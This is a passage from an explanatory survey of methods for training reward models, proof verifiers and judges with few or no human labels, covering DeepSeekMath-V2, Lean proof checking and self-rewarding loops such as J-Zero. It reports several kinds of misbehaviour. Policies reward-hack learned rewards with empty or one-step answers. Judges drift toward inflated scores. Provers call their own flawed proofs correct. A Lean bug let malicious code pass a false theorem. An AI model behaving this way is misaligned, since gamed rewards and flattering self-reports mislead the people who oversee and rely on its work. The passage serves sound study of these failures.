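| 2B head | 70.8 | 66.9 | – |
| 8B head | 65.9 | 68.2 | – |
| 32B head | 73.3 | 72.4 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 72.8 | 65.8 | 59.7 |
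| Qwen3-VL-32B as a judge | – | – | 64.6 |

The 32B head beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench and roughly tied with it on the other two benchmarks. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so it was an old baseline by October 2026. The Qwen model underneath the head is a stronger baseline. When Li and colleagues prompted it to act as a judge on MMRB2, it scored 4.7 points higher than the head. They didn't try this on the other benchmarks. The head needs much less compute to run, since it processes each answer once and generates no text, while the judge generates a verdict for each order of the answers.

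VL-RewardBench also suits this training. Of its 1,247 pairs, 749 test for hallucination, meaning claims about things that aren't in the image, and altered captions contain this kind of error. The 32B head got 81.0% of those pairs right, but only 47.5% of the 181 general pairs, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

The 8B head's low score on Multimodal RewardBench comes mostly from one category, safety and bias, where it got 18.7% of pairs right and the 2B head got 99.8%. The gap has to do with answer length much more than safety, as the 2B head tends to give higher scores to shorter answers and the 8B head to longer ones. Both learned from the same kind of pairs, so the reward also depends on the frozen model. Without this category and visual question answering, the 8B head leads by 65.8 to 60.2 on the remaining five.

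Li and colleagues did not train a head on human preference labels, so their closest comparison is with RLAIF-V, a curated dataset whose preferences come from AI feedback. With a frozen 2B model and 15,000 pairs of each kind, heads trained on altered captions scored 67.9 to 70.9 on VL-RewardBench, and a head trained on RLAIF-V scored 66.0. But when the researchers trained the whole model on the RLAIF-V pairs, it scored 61.3 on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, where the altered-caption heads scored at most 58.4.

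### Two heads with the same score

Li and colleagues tested whether one can tell from a benchmark score what a head rewards. They divided their altered captions using CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. They then trained one 2B head on the edits that lowered CLIP's score most and another on edits that hardly changed it, using 15,000 pairs for each.

| Test | Edits that CLIP noticed | Edits that CLIP missed |
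|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 60.3 | 59.7 |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 78.4 | 72.0 |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 56.8 | 63.4 |

The first row gives no reason to prefer either head, but they differ by 6.4 points in judging hallucination. With 749 pairs, that difference is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The reasoning gap is based on 317 pairs and is weaker evidence.

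It is less clear what the two heads learned differently. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a text, and the captions average 150 words. In 43% of the pairs, the edit came too late for CLIP to read it. The second head may have learned from edits that came later in the caption, rather than from subtler ones. One category of another benchmark also showed the difference between the heads, so the result is a stronger reason to distrust a single average score than to distrust benchmarks in general.

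Benchmark scores were worse predictors of which head would be useful. Reward models often have to pick the best of several answers from one policy, so the researchers had an 8B policy answer 500 hard questions about images 16 times each. The 2B head picked a correct answer for 77.6% of the questions and the 8B head for 74.0%, although the 8B head had scored higher on VL-RewardBench. Choosing the answer to which the untrained 2B model assigned the highest probability worked about as well, at 76.0%.

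On captioning, the captions chosen by the altered-caption heads were no better than the policy's default caption. The heads ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, but they couldn't tell which of 16 naturally written captions was the most accurate. The gap between planted and natural errors appeared again here, and it made the reward model almost useless for the task that its training data resembled most.

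### Retraining on the policy's own mistakes

If the worse answers decide what the head rewards, one remedy is to take those answers from the policy itself. Li and colleagues collected answers from 2B and 8B policies, checked them automatically, and paired right answers with wrong ones to the same prompt. The verifier compared answers to questions with known answers and checked captions using CHAIR, which compares the objects a caption mentions with those listed for the image in COCO, a labelled photo collection. This produced 3,462 pairs, about 70% of them from questions.

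About 37% of default captions mentioned an absent object. When a head trained on these pairs chose among 16 captions, that share fell by 5.1 points, to 32%. Always picking the best caption would have lowered it to about 8%. Another head, trained without any pairs from one of the two sets of captioning prompts, still reduced hallucination on that set by 4.1 points.

On VL-RewardBench, the new head scored 61.5, compared with 67.9 for the head it replaced. Its accuracy on the hallucination pairs fell from 76.9% to 68.8%, yet it reduced hallucination more than the old head did in use. Li and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark comparing answers from other models, whereas in use the head chose among one policy's own attempts.

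The trade-off may not be necessary. On MMRB2's reasoning pairs, the new head scored slightly higher, 53.9 to 53.3. At 4B parameters, a head trained on altered captions and then on verified answers scored 69.0 on VL-RewardBench, one point above the altered-caption head. But the researchers didn't test whether that head reduced hallucination.

CHAIR provided both the caption labels and the final measurement, so the improvement means fewer mentions of absent objects from COCO's list. It is little evidence about other errors or about whether the captions stayed as informative. A similar experiment with generated images used an object detector as the verifier. The retrained 8B head picked an image that passed the check 5.4 percentage points more often than random selection.

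The evidence for training a policy this way is weaker. Li and colleagues used DPO to train a policy on three sets of its own answers. The hallucination rate fell from 44.6% to 39.0% with pairs ranked by an altered-caption head, 41.4% with verified pairs and 41.2% with randomly ordered pairs. Training on the head's pairs also made captions 7% shorter, which leaves fewer chances to mention something absent. Because randomly ordered pairs lowered the rate slightly more than verified pairs, the researchers conclude that the benefit of the ranking is still unproven.

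### Where trusted labels entered

The altered captions needed no preference labels, but Li and colleagues used the labels in Multimodal RewardBench to choose which layer to read. The most accurate layer was four before the last in the 2B model and twelve before the last in the 8B and 32B models. In the 4B model, the chosen layer scored 5.8 points higher than the last layer on the five categories used to choose it, and 2.1 points higher on VL-RewardBench, which was not used in the choice. Without those labels, the method would still have worked, but probably with some loss of accuracy.

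Trusted labels mattered more for the improvement in captioning. COCO's object lists and the answer keys determined which of the policy's answers counted as right. Nobody had to read those answers, but Yang and colleagues observe that in automatic checks of this kind, human influence remains in the target attached to each task.

People also decided that the program should alter words for colours, numbers, sizes and positions, and that list serves the same purpose as a written criterion. For other kinds of quality, such as whether a caption mentions what matters in the image, there is no obvious word to swap.

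### Continuations of web pages

Several of the same researchers had already trained reward models on plain text. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) split passages from web pages about maths into an opening of 512 tokens and a continuation of 1,024. They treated the real continuation as the better answer and the continuations of other passages in the batch as worse. They used only 11 million tokens for training.

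Judging by the density ratio, this mainly teaches a model whether a continuation belongs with its opening, rather than whether it is correct. The choice of worse answers made a large difference here too. When passages could break in mid-sentence, a batch often contained neighbouring parts of one page, so the wrong continuations were on nearly the same topic as the right one. The RewardBench 2 score then rose by up to 7.7 points overall, and by 16.1 on maths. When sentences were kept whole, the passages in a batch were less closely related and the overall gain was 0.8 points. These are the highest gains at any point in training, so selecting them also relied on the benchmark's labels.

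The resulting scores were low, ranging from 33.2 to 57.0 across four starting models on a test where guessing scores about 25. The 3B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on curated preferences, scored 74.7.

The reward models look more competitive as a source of rewards, but their training on web pages adds little. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against the 7B reward model raised its accuracy on MATH from 26.8% to 42.0%, compared with 43.9% for the better of two Skywork models. Using the same 7B model with an untrained, random head as the reward gave 39.9%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the web training. Across two policies and two maths tests, the web training added between 0.7 and 2.1 points over this control.

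Web text may be more useful as preparation for training on preference labels. When Fan and colleagues later trained on curated preference data, the RewardBench 2 score rose by 10.4 points if they started from the web-trained model and by 6.5 if they started from the original base model. Starting from an instruction-tuned model gave a larger gain of 13.1 points.

### Finding the first wrong step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Training one usually requires either expert marks for each step or known answers to check the result against. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses neither. Like ICM, the method looks for a set of marks that is plausible as a whole according to a language model.

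They score each possible position of the first mistake by writing "+" after every earlier step and "−" after the mistaken one, then adding up the log probabilities that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gives to those marks. If the model gives "+" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 in a three-step solution, a first mistake at step 3 has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50, compared with 0.22 for no mistake, 0.18 for step 2 and 0.10 for step 1.

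The researchers put about 13 marked solutions in one prompt, so the earlier ones served as examples for the later ones. They then trained a version of the same model to propose positions that score well together. As with ICM, giving every solution the same label could score misleadingly well, so they added a penalty that applies when more than about three-quarters of a batch is labelled as having either a mistake in the first step or no mistake.

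Judging solutions together helped. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake, the trained model scored 58.3 on school maths and 39.8 on the hardest set, compared with 49.8 and 26.6 for the original model judging each solution separately. (The score combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions.)

Gadetsky and colleagues also trained a second version of their model on the same solutions, this time with the human step labels. When each model picked the best of eight solutions, the version trained without labels averaged 60.1% accuracy and the version trained with them averaged 60.0%. Eight other supervised models scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test barely distinguishes good process reward models from mediocre ones.

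When the human-labelled twin provided the reward for reinforcement learning, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 iterations, as the policy learned to write empty or meaningless answers that the reward model scored highly. With the unsupervised model, training finished without reward hacking. For the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using the unsupervised model also gave an average accuracy about four points higher than rewarding correct final answers did.

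Qwen2.5-7B also learned to exploit the unsupervised reward model. After about 100 iterations, it wrote one correct opening step and stopped, which could earn a reward of 0.98 or more. To find out why the failures differed, the researchers trained another reward model by ordinary supervised learning on the unsupervised model's labels. With this model, the policy no longer wrote empty answers but put its whole solution into a single long step. This suggests that the labels, more than the training method, determined which weakness the policy found.

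For runs that collapsed, Gadetsky and colleagues reported the last usable checkpoint before the collapse. They could identify this checkpoint because answers suddenly became very short or the policy changed abruptly. A policy that earned high rewards with wrong solutions of normal length would be harder to detect without known answers.

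## DeepSeekMath-V2: a proof verifier that comes to label its own training data

Known answers can expose a policy that earns high rewards for wrong solutions, but a mathematical proof often has no final answer to check, so someone has to follow the argument and look for gaps. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier to do this, then used its scores to reward a model that writes proofs. Mathematicians supplied the first labels, but by the end of training the verifier was labelling new proofs without the mathematicians' help.

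The researchers saw two problems with rewarding correct final answers. A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and models trained this way often judged wrong proofs valid, even ones with obvious errors.

### Expert scores for proofs

1. The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website about competition maths. They favoured olympiads, team selection tests and recent problems that explicitly ask for a proof.
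2. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its first attempts were short and full of errors, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds.
3. Mathematical experts scored a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap got 0.
4. The verifier learned to predict these scores through GRPO. It reads the problem and the proof, without a reference solution, then lists any flaws and gives a score.

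The reward for the predicted score s′ is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score. If the expert gave 0, predicting 0 earns 1 and predicting 0.5 earns 0.5. The researchers multiplied this reward by a format reward, which is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

Like J1's reward, this one does not depend on the reasons given for the score. Suppose a proof divides by a number that could be zero, and the expert scores it 0. If the verifier misses this error but wrongly flags a valid step and also gives 0, it earns the full reward. Its criticism would not help anyone repair the proof.

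### Meta-verification

To fix this, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's written analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. The experts considered whether the flaws it reported were real and whether they justified its score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these grades. The verifier's reward then became

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Because the terms multiply, an analysis that lists only invented flaws earns nothing even if its score is right. The researchers trained the improved verifier on both kinds of expert labels so that one model could check proofs and analyses.

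On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, and its grades had also been the training reward. The average would have risen even if the verifier had partly learned to get higher grades without writing better analyses. The researchers don't report how experts graded the new analyses.

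Meta-verification also covers only one kind of mistake. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no errors, even when the proof has obvious ones. A missed flaw therefore lowers the verifier's reward only through R_score, which requires a correct score for the proof. As long as experts supply those scores, R_score and the meta-verification reward complement each other.

### Rewarding the prover for admitting mistakes

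The proof-writing model, or prover, started from the verifier's weights and learned to write proofs that the verifier scored highly. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore gave it a reward for both parts:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_self)

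R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof. R_self is high when the prover's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and the flaws it reports are real. A worthless proof presented as correct earns 0, the same proof with an accurate account of its flaws earns 0.24, and a correct proof that the prover rates as correct earns 1. The verifier determines what counts as correct in each case, so the prover is learning to assess its own proofs as the verifier would.

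*FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar scale, with an answer key in place of the learned verifier. The models received a reward of 1 for a right answer they labelled right, 0.5 for a right answer they labelled wrong, and 0.25 for a wrong answer they labelled wrong. The answer key is a trusted signal, but this method works only where a final answer exists, and a wrong argument that reaches the right answer still passes.

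### Labels without experts

As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and took the experts longer to find. Shao and colleagues began by showing the experts several of the verifier's analyses of each proof. They noticed that extra analyses made it more likely that one would point out a real flaw, and that checking a reported flaw was easier than finding one. They then automated the whole process:

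1. The verifier analyses a proof n times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the model checks that analysis m times. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of the checks confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses gave the lowest score that appeared, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

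In an illustrative case with n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2, five analyses give the proof 1, one gives it 0.5 and two give it 0. If most of the checks confirm both zeros, the proof is labelled 0. If they confirm only one zero, the proof goes to an expert or is discarded. If they reject all three criticisms, the proof is labelled 1. The threshold k prevents a single invented flaw that gets past the checks from lowering a good proof's label.

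In the last two training iterations, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks found the labels "aligned well with expert judgments". They don't give an agreement rate, the number of proofs the experts checked or how those proofs were chosen. They also leave out n, m and k and the number of expert labels used earlier. The most useful figure would be how often experts found a flaw in proofs labelled 1, because easy cases alone could make overall agreement high.

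The automatic labels still depended on human judgment, because the model that produced them had learned from expert scores what makes a proof rigorous and from expert grades what makes a criticism fair. So a verifier trained on expert labels can continue for at least two rounds without new ones, but we can't tell from this result whether a verifier could get started without any.

### When every attempt misses the flaw

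The procedure relies on repeated attempts catching what a single attempt would miss. Suppose the verifier notices a certain flaw with probability 0.2 each time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 64 of them all miss it is 0.8^64, or about one in 1.6 million. (DeepSeek used 64 analyses per proof in its competition tests.)

Now suppose that the verifier finds the flaw 25% of the time in four-fifths of flawed proofs, and never in the remaining fifth. A single attempt still succeeds 20% of the time on average, but 64 attempts all miss the flaw in one flawed proof out of five. A thousand attempts would miss those flaws too. Meta-verification can't help either, because the verifier has reported no flaw for it to check.

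The procedure labels those proofs 1, and the next verifier trains on them. If that verifier found the flaw in one of them and scored the proof 0, its score reward would be 1 − |0 − 1| = 0, so training would discourage the correct score. The prover gets full marks for any proof whose errors fall in the blind spot, so training also encourages it to write more such proofs.

### Competition results and who graded them

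The published results come from two kinds of grader.

| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a North American undergraduate contest | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | 99.0% on the basic half, 61.9% on the advanced half | Experts |
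| 91 in-house problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of maths | Its own verifier |
| Shortlisted problems for IMO 2024 | Scores rose as the prover made more revisions | Its own verifier |

The ProofBench percentages are from The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*. The best human score on the Putnam was 90.

The expert-graded results are strong evidence that the training worked. DeepSeek arranged the grading itself, but fully solving 20 of the 24 contest problems is hard to explain by generous marking. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is much weaker evidence, because only DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to satisfy a version of the verifier that did the grading.

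The contest results also required a lot of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then used the criticisms to revise the best proofs, stopping when one passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. On these problems, at least, the verifier could mostly tell a finished proof from an unfinished one. Every problem that experts marked as fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 analyses, and on the others the model usually identified the real flaws in its own work.

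### Repeated checking in later systems

The closest successor so far is NVIDIA's *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026). The team reused most of DeepSeek's reward design to train one version of their Nemotron 3 Ultra model, but dropped the reward for self-assessment. They fine-tuned another version on machine-generated data, including 236,360 analyses of proofs and 52,016 checks of such analyses. The combined system entered IMO 2026, and this time official IMO graders marked the proofs. It scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff.

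During its search, the system accepted a proof only if both trained versions each gave it full marks eight times. The researchers tested this rule on 300 difficult proofs, using the judgments of a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the standard.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning version, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
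| Fine-tuned version, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both versions, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

Moshkov and colleagues tolerated the many false rejections because a rejected proof could still be revised, while accepting a wrong proof could end the search. Most of the benefit came from combining two verifiers with different weaknesses. The fine-tuned version accepted eight wrong proofs on its own, and the other version rejected six of them. Adding eight judgments from the original, more lenient Nemotron model removed two more proofs, both correct.

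One of the accepted proofs is an example of a blind spot. It wrongly assumed that the columns in the problem could be rearranged without loss of generality, and a counterexample disproved its answer. All three versions of Nemotron gave it full marks all eight times. The jury caught this error, but models from different developers can share errors too. At IMO 2026, the system's own verifier and the jury both estimated a total score of about 32, two points above the official score, and both overrated the solutions to the same two problems.

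*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests repetition more directly, since experts labelled its proofs. It contains 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems, chosen because a verifier had found them hard to judge. GPT-5.5 accepted 26.7% of the invalid proofs and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62.1%. GPT-5.5 made relatively few reasoning errors in its own proofs, yet such errors accounted for two-thirds of the invalid proofs it accepted.

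Kong and colleagues then trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations plus some repaired proofs. Like DeepSeek, they found it useful to reward the explanation as well as the verdict, which raised the share of invalid proofs the verifier rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%. But their meta-verifier's task was easier than DeepSeek's because it could compare each explanation with an expert's.

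The fully trained verifier accepted 23% of invalid proofs in a single pass. Requiring eight passes to agree lowered this to 15%. If its mistakes had been independent and equally likely on every invalid proof, the figure would have been 0.23^8, or less than 0.001%. The test had only 94 proofs, but the gap between 15% and 0.001% is far too large to be noise. Most of the verifier's mistakes fell on the same proofs each time, which limited how much repetition could help.

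More reinforcement learning may not remove these blind spots. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved their verifiers' scores on proofs but not their precision on problems with final answers. They concluded that current models often reward a solution's style or procedure rather than its mathematical validity.

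### What a formal proof checker settles

In Lean, the best-known formal proof checker in this field, both the theorem and its proof are computer code. A program called the kernel accepts the proof only if the theorem follows from the axioms and definitions by the rules of logic. A policy can't get a proof accepted by using a confident tone or a plausible shortcut, and checking the same proof again gives the same result.

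This makes Lean a much stronger trusted signal than a learned verifier, and several of the major AI proofs of 2026 came with Lean code. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI released a formal Lean proof with its result that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. Formal systems can also compete on olympiad problems. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025.

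The disadvantage is that somebody has to express the theorem in Lean, and Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, has a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean is aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

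People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally added a condition that no numbers satisfy, the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof that had no bearing on Fermat's problem.

Experts can usually spot such mistakes in a short statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, and the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that, as of November 2026, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The post argues that the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. Presumably,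 a wrong definition would have made the theorem false.

Readers also have to check which theorem the code proves. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries.

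Lean's reference manual recommends a tool called comparator for AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. A trusted person first writes the statement in a separate file, without a proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms, and it can run several independently written kernels. People still have to read the statement and any definitions that don't come from a trusted library, but they no longer have to read the proof, which can be very long (Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines).

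The software can also have bugs. The July release of Lean (2026) fixed one that let malicious code get a false theorem past the kernel, even with comparator. An independent kernel, nanoda, didn't have the same bug, but the person who found it showed that a proof could exploit the Lean bug together with a separate one in nanoda. Once someone finds a bug like these, programmers can fix it for every later proof.

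### Translating between ordinary and formal proofs

Most mathematical proofs, including those that DeepSeekMath-V2 writes, are in ordinary language. Translating them into Lean brings back some of the uncertainty that Lean's checker removes. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that OpenAI's formal Navier–Stokes proof doesn't correspond to its written one. The formal theorem can still hold, because Lean checked its proof directly. But if the two proofs differ, that check gives no assurance that the written one is correct.

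The same issue arises when Lean supplies the reward for training. In *JURY-RL* (2026), a method for training on maths problems without known answers, the model's votes select a candidate answer and Lean checks it. A translator turns the question and answer into a formal statement, and a separate consistency checker compares its meaning with the original. An error at this stage could lead to a wrong answer being rewarded even though the formal proof is valid. Yang and colleagues group such mismatches with incomplete software tests, because in both cases a policy can earn a high reward without doing what people intended.

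*LeanPRM* (2026) instead trains a verifier for ordinary proofs by using Lean, a proof checker, to supervise individual steps. If this works well, Lean could do part of the work that mathematicians did for DeepSeek. The verifier would still be a learned model, so people would need to test it on proofs whose validity they already knew.

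## J-Zero: a judge retrained alongside the model it scores

DeepSeek kept retraining its verifier as its prover improved, but it began with expert scores for proofs. J-Zero, a method from August 2026, also retrains its judge, but for everyday requests such as planning a holiday, which have no proof or answer key. One model writes tasks, another answers them, and a third, the Judge, scores the answers. The Judge then learns from newly constructed pairs before the next round. Earlier training loops relied on a model's own verdicts or used no judge, and their models soon stopped improving.

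### Models that judge their own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a single model write answers and judge them. They wanted to avoid a frozen reward model, which can't improve while the policy does.

They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A model wrote the reasoning in the judging examples, and the researchers kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings. The loop then had three steps:

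1. A separate chat model writes new prompts.
2. The model writes four answers to each prompt and scores each one out of five, averaging three attempts.
3. The answers with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs.

The researchers tested the model on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The model won 9.9% of comparisons before the loop began, 15.4% after one round of DPO and 20.4% after two. Its answers also became more than twice as long, which may have raised its win rate, since model judges tend to favour long answers.

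The model also became better at judging, mostly because of the human rankings. Its agreement with people on held-out pairs was 65.1% without the judging examples and 78.7% with them. The two rounds of DPO added another three points. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually, but they stopped too early to see that happen.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the loop for four rounds with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that it stalled. On a version of AlpacaEval 2 that corrects for answer length, the score rose by 4.5 points in the third round but only 0.6 in the fourth. They suspected this was because the loop never trained the model's judging directly. So they gave the model a third role, meta-judge, in which it reads two judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. They then used DPO to train the model on pairs of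 judgments as well as pairs of answers.

With the meta-judge, the score after four rounds was 39.4%, compared with 35.5% without it and 22.9% for the original Llama. But the judging quickly became biased. The meta-judge preferred the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time one round later. The judge learned to give nearly every answer a high score, and its average for the same set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The meta-judge also increasingly favoured whichever judgment came first. The researchers stopped training the judge after two rounds and trained only the model's answering in the last two.

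It isn't clear that the final judge was better than the untrained Llama. On 170 pairs where GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict, the final model agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time and the untrained Llama 56.0%. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists shared biases among the unsolved problems in meta-judging. Shared biases are hard to avoid when the judge and the meta-judge are the same model.

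### R-Zero and G-Zero: loops without a judge

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the judge with a majority vote. One copy of a base model, the Challenger, writes maths questions, and a second copy, the Solver, answers each question ten times. The most common answer counts as correct.

The Challenger earns 1 − 2|p − ½| minus a penalty for repetitive questions, where p is the share of answers that match the majority. Before the penalty, it earns 1 for a question on which five of the ten answers agree and 0.2 for one on which nine agree. The Challenger therefore learns to write questions that the Solver finds difficult but not impossible. The Solver then trains with GRPO on questions where three to seven answers agreed, and earns 1 for each answer that matches the majority.

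Three rounds of training raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven maths benchmarks by about 6.5 points. In the fourth round, the average fell from 49.1 to 46.5. The majority-vote labels had been getting less accurate throughout. They matched GPT-4o's answers, which were taken as correct, 79% of the time in the first round and 63% in the third.

Something besides wrong labels probably contributed to the collapse. In a separate check using Gemini's answers, the 4B model was still improving when only 48.8% of its labels were right, while a 0.6B model began to decline when 70.6% were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on data it generates also makes its output less varied or amplifies its biases.

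Majority voting works only when answers can match, so it can't help a model write a better email. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to open-ended tasks by using hints. One model writes a task and a hint. The other answers once without the hint and once with it, and DPO trains it on these constructed pairs to prefer the answer written with the hint.

The first model earns its reward for hints that would change the answer. For each token of the answer written without the hint, the researchers measure how much the hint lowers its log probability:

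δ = average of [log p(token | task) − log p(token | task, hint)]

If a hint halves the probability of every token, δ is log 2, or about 0.69. A high δ means the hint makes the original answer less likely, but a misleading hint could do that too. The paper's theoretical guarantee assumes the hinted answers are usually better. The researchers trained only on the half of pairs with the lowest δ, partly because a hint with a very high δ may give the answer away.

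The gains were small. Over two rounds, the average score across chat, instruction following and maths rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### The ceiling set by a fixed judge

Huang, Liu and colleagues left out the judge because a policy may learn to exploit a judge's bias toward certain styles, and because a fixed judge may limit how far the policy can improve.

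The limit comes from how well the judge can distinguish between answers. Early in training, a judge might score two answers 0.2 and 0.8, so GRPO trains the policy to favor the second. Later, the policy may write answers that the judge scores almost equally. If two answers get exactly the same score, comparing them provides no training signal for GRPO.

Near-ties may be worse, because GRPO usually divides the differences between rewards by their spread. Scores of 0.970 and 0.972 then change the policy about as much as scores of 0.2 and 0.8 would, so training continues at full strength on differences that may be meaningless. A fixed judge may therefore no longer be able to guide the policy towards better answers, even if they exist.

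This limit concerns recognising good answers, which is a different ability from writing them. A judge can help train a policy to write better answers than the judge could, as long as the judge still ranks those answers correctly.

### One round of J-Zero

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tried to raise this ceiling by retraining the Judge in every round. The Challenger and the Solver start from the same base model, either Qwen3-4B-Base or Qwen3-8B-Base. The Judge is a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters.

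One of the Challenger's tasks was to plan a week in Paris for a family from New York with children aged 8 and 10. A round with tasks like this one goes as follows:

1. The Solver answers each of the Challenger's tasks several times, and the Judge gives every answer a score between 0 and 1. If the Solver's Paris plans average 0.8, the Challenger earns 0.2, minus a penalty for repetitive tasks. GRPO trains the Challenger to write tasks that the Solver handles badly.
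2. The Challenger writes a larger set of tasks. The researchers keep those on which the Judge's scores vary most, because the Solver can learn more from a task that it sometimes does well and sometimes badly.
3. The Solver trains on these tasks with GRPO, using the Judge's scores as rewards.
4. The Judge trains on constructed pairs from a separate set of tasks, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

Half of the Judge's pairs compare an answer from the Solver with one from the Challenger. Both answer the Paris task, and the Solver's answer counts as better because the Solver has trained to answer tasks well, while the Challenger has trained only to make them difficult.

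The other half compare an answer the Solver writes in a single attempt with one it completes in parts. For the Paris task, the Challenger splits the work into transport, hotels, daily activities, restaurants and layout. The Solver completes each part, and the Challenger combines the results into a plan that counts as the better of the two. The idea comes from iterated amplification, a 2018 proposal for using a weak system on small parts of a problem that it couldn't solve reliably as a whole. Chu and colleagues wanted the Judge to see answers better than the Solver's usual ones, so that it could recognise them when the Solver started to write them.

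### Labels that don't come from the Judge's scores

Self-Rewarding Language Models uses the judge's scores to decide which answer in a pair is better, so if the judge overrates long answers, training reinforces the mistake. J-Zero instead ranks the two answers by who wrote them and how. If the Judge scores the Challenger's Paris plan above the Solver's, the label still favours the Solver's plan, and training pushes the Judge to change its ranking.

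The Judge still indirectly influences the pairs it trains on. The Challenger and the Solver began as the same model, and the Solver's answers have changed mainly because it trained for higher scores from the Judge. If the Judge scores padded answers higher, the Solver will pad its answers more than the Challenger does. Training on the pairs will then strengthen the Judge's bias toward padding. This follows from the density ratio in Li and colleagues' work on captions, where a reward model learned to reward whatever distinguished the better answers from the worse ones.

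The subtask pairs partly guard against this. In those pairs, the Solver's ordinary answer is the worse one, and the Challenger writes the final text of the better one. The Judge therefore can't succeed simply by recognising the Solver's style, although it could still learn to recognise the style of the combined answers.

### How often the assumed order was right

Chu and colleagues showed the pairs to Claude Opus 4.8 and asked which answer was better. They tried each pair in both orders and dropped ties.

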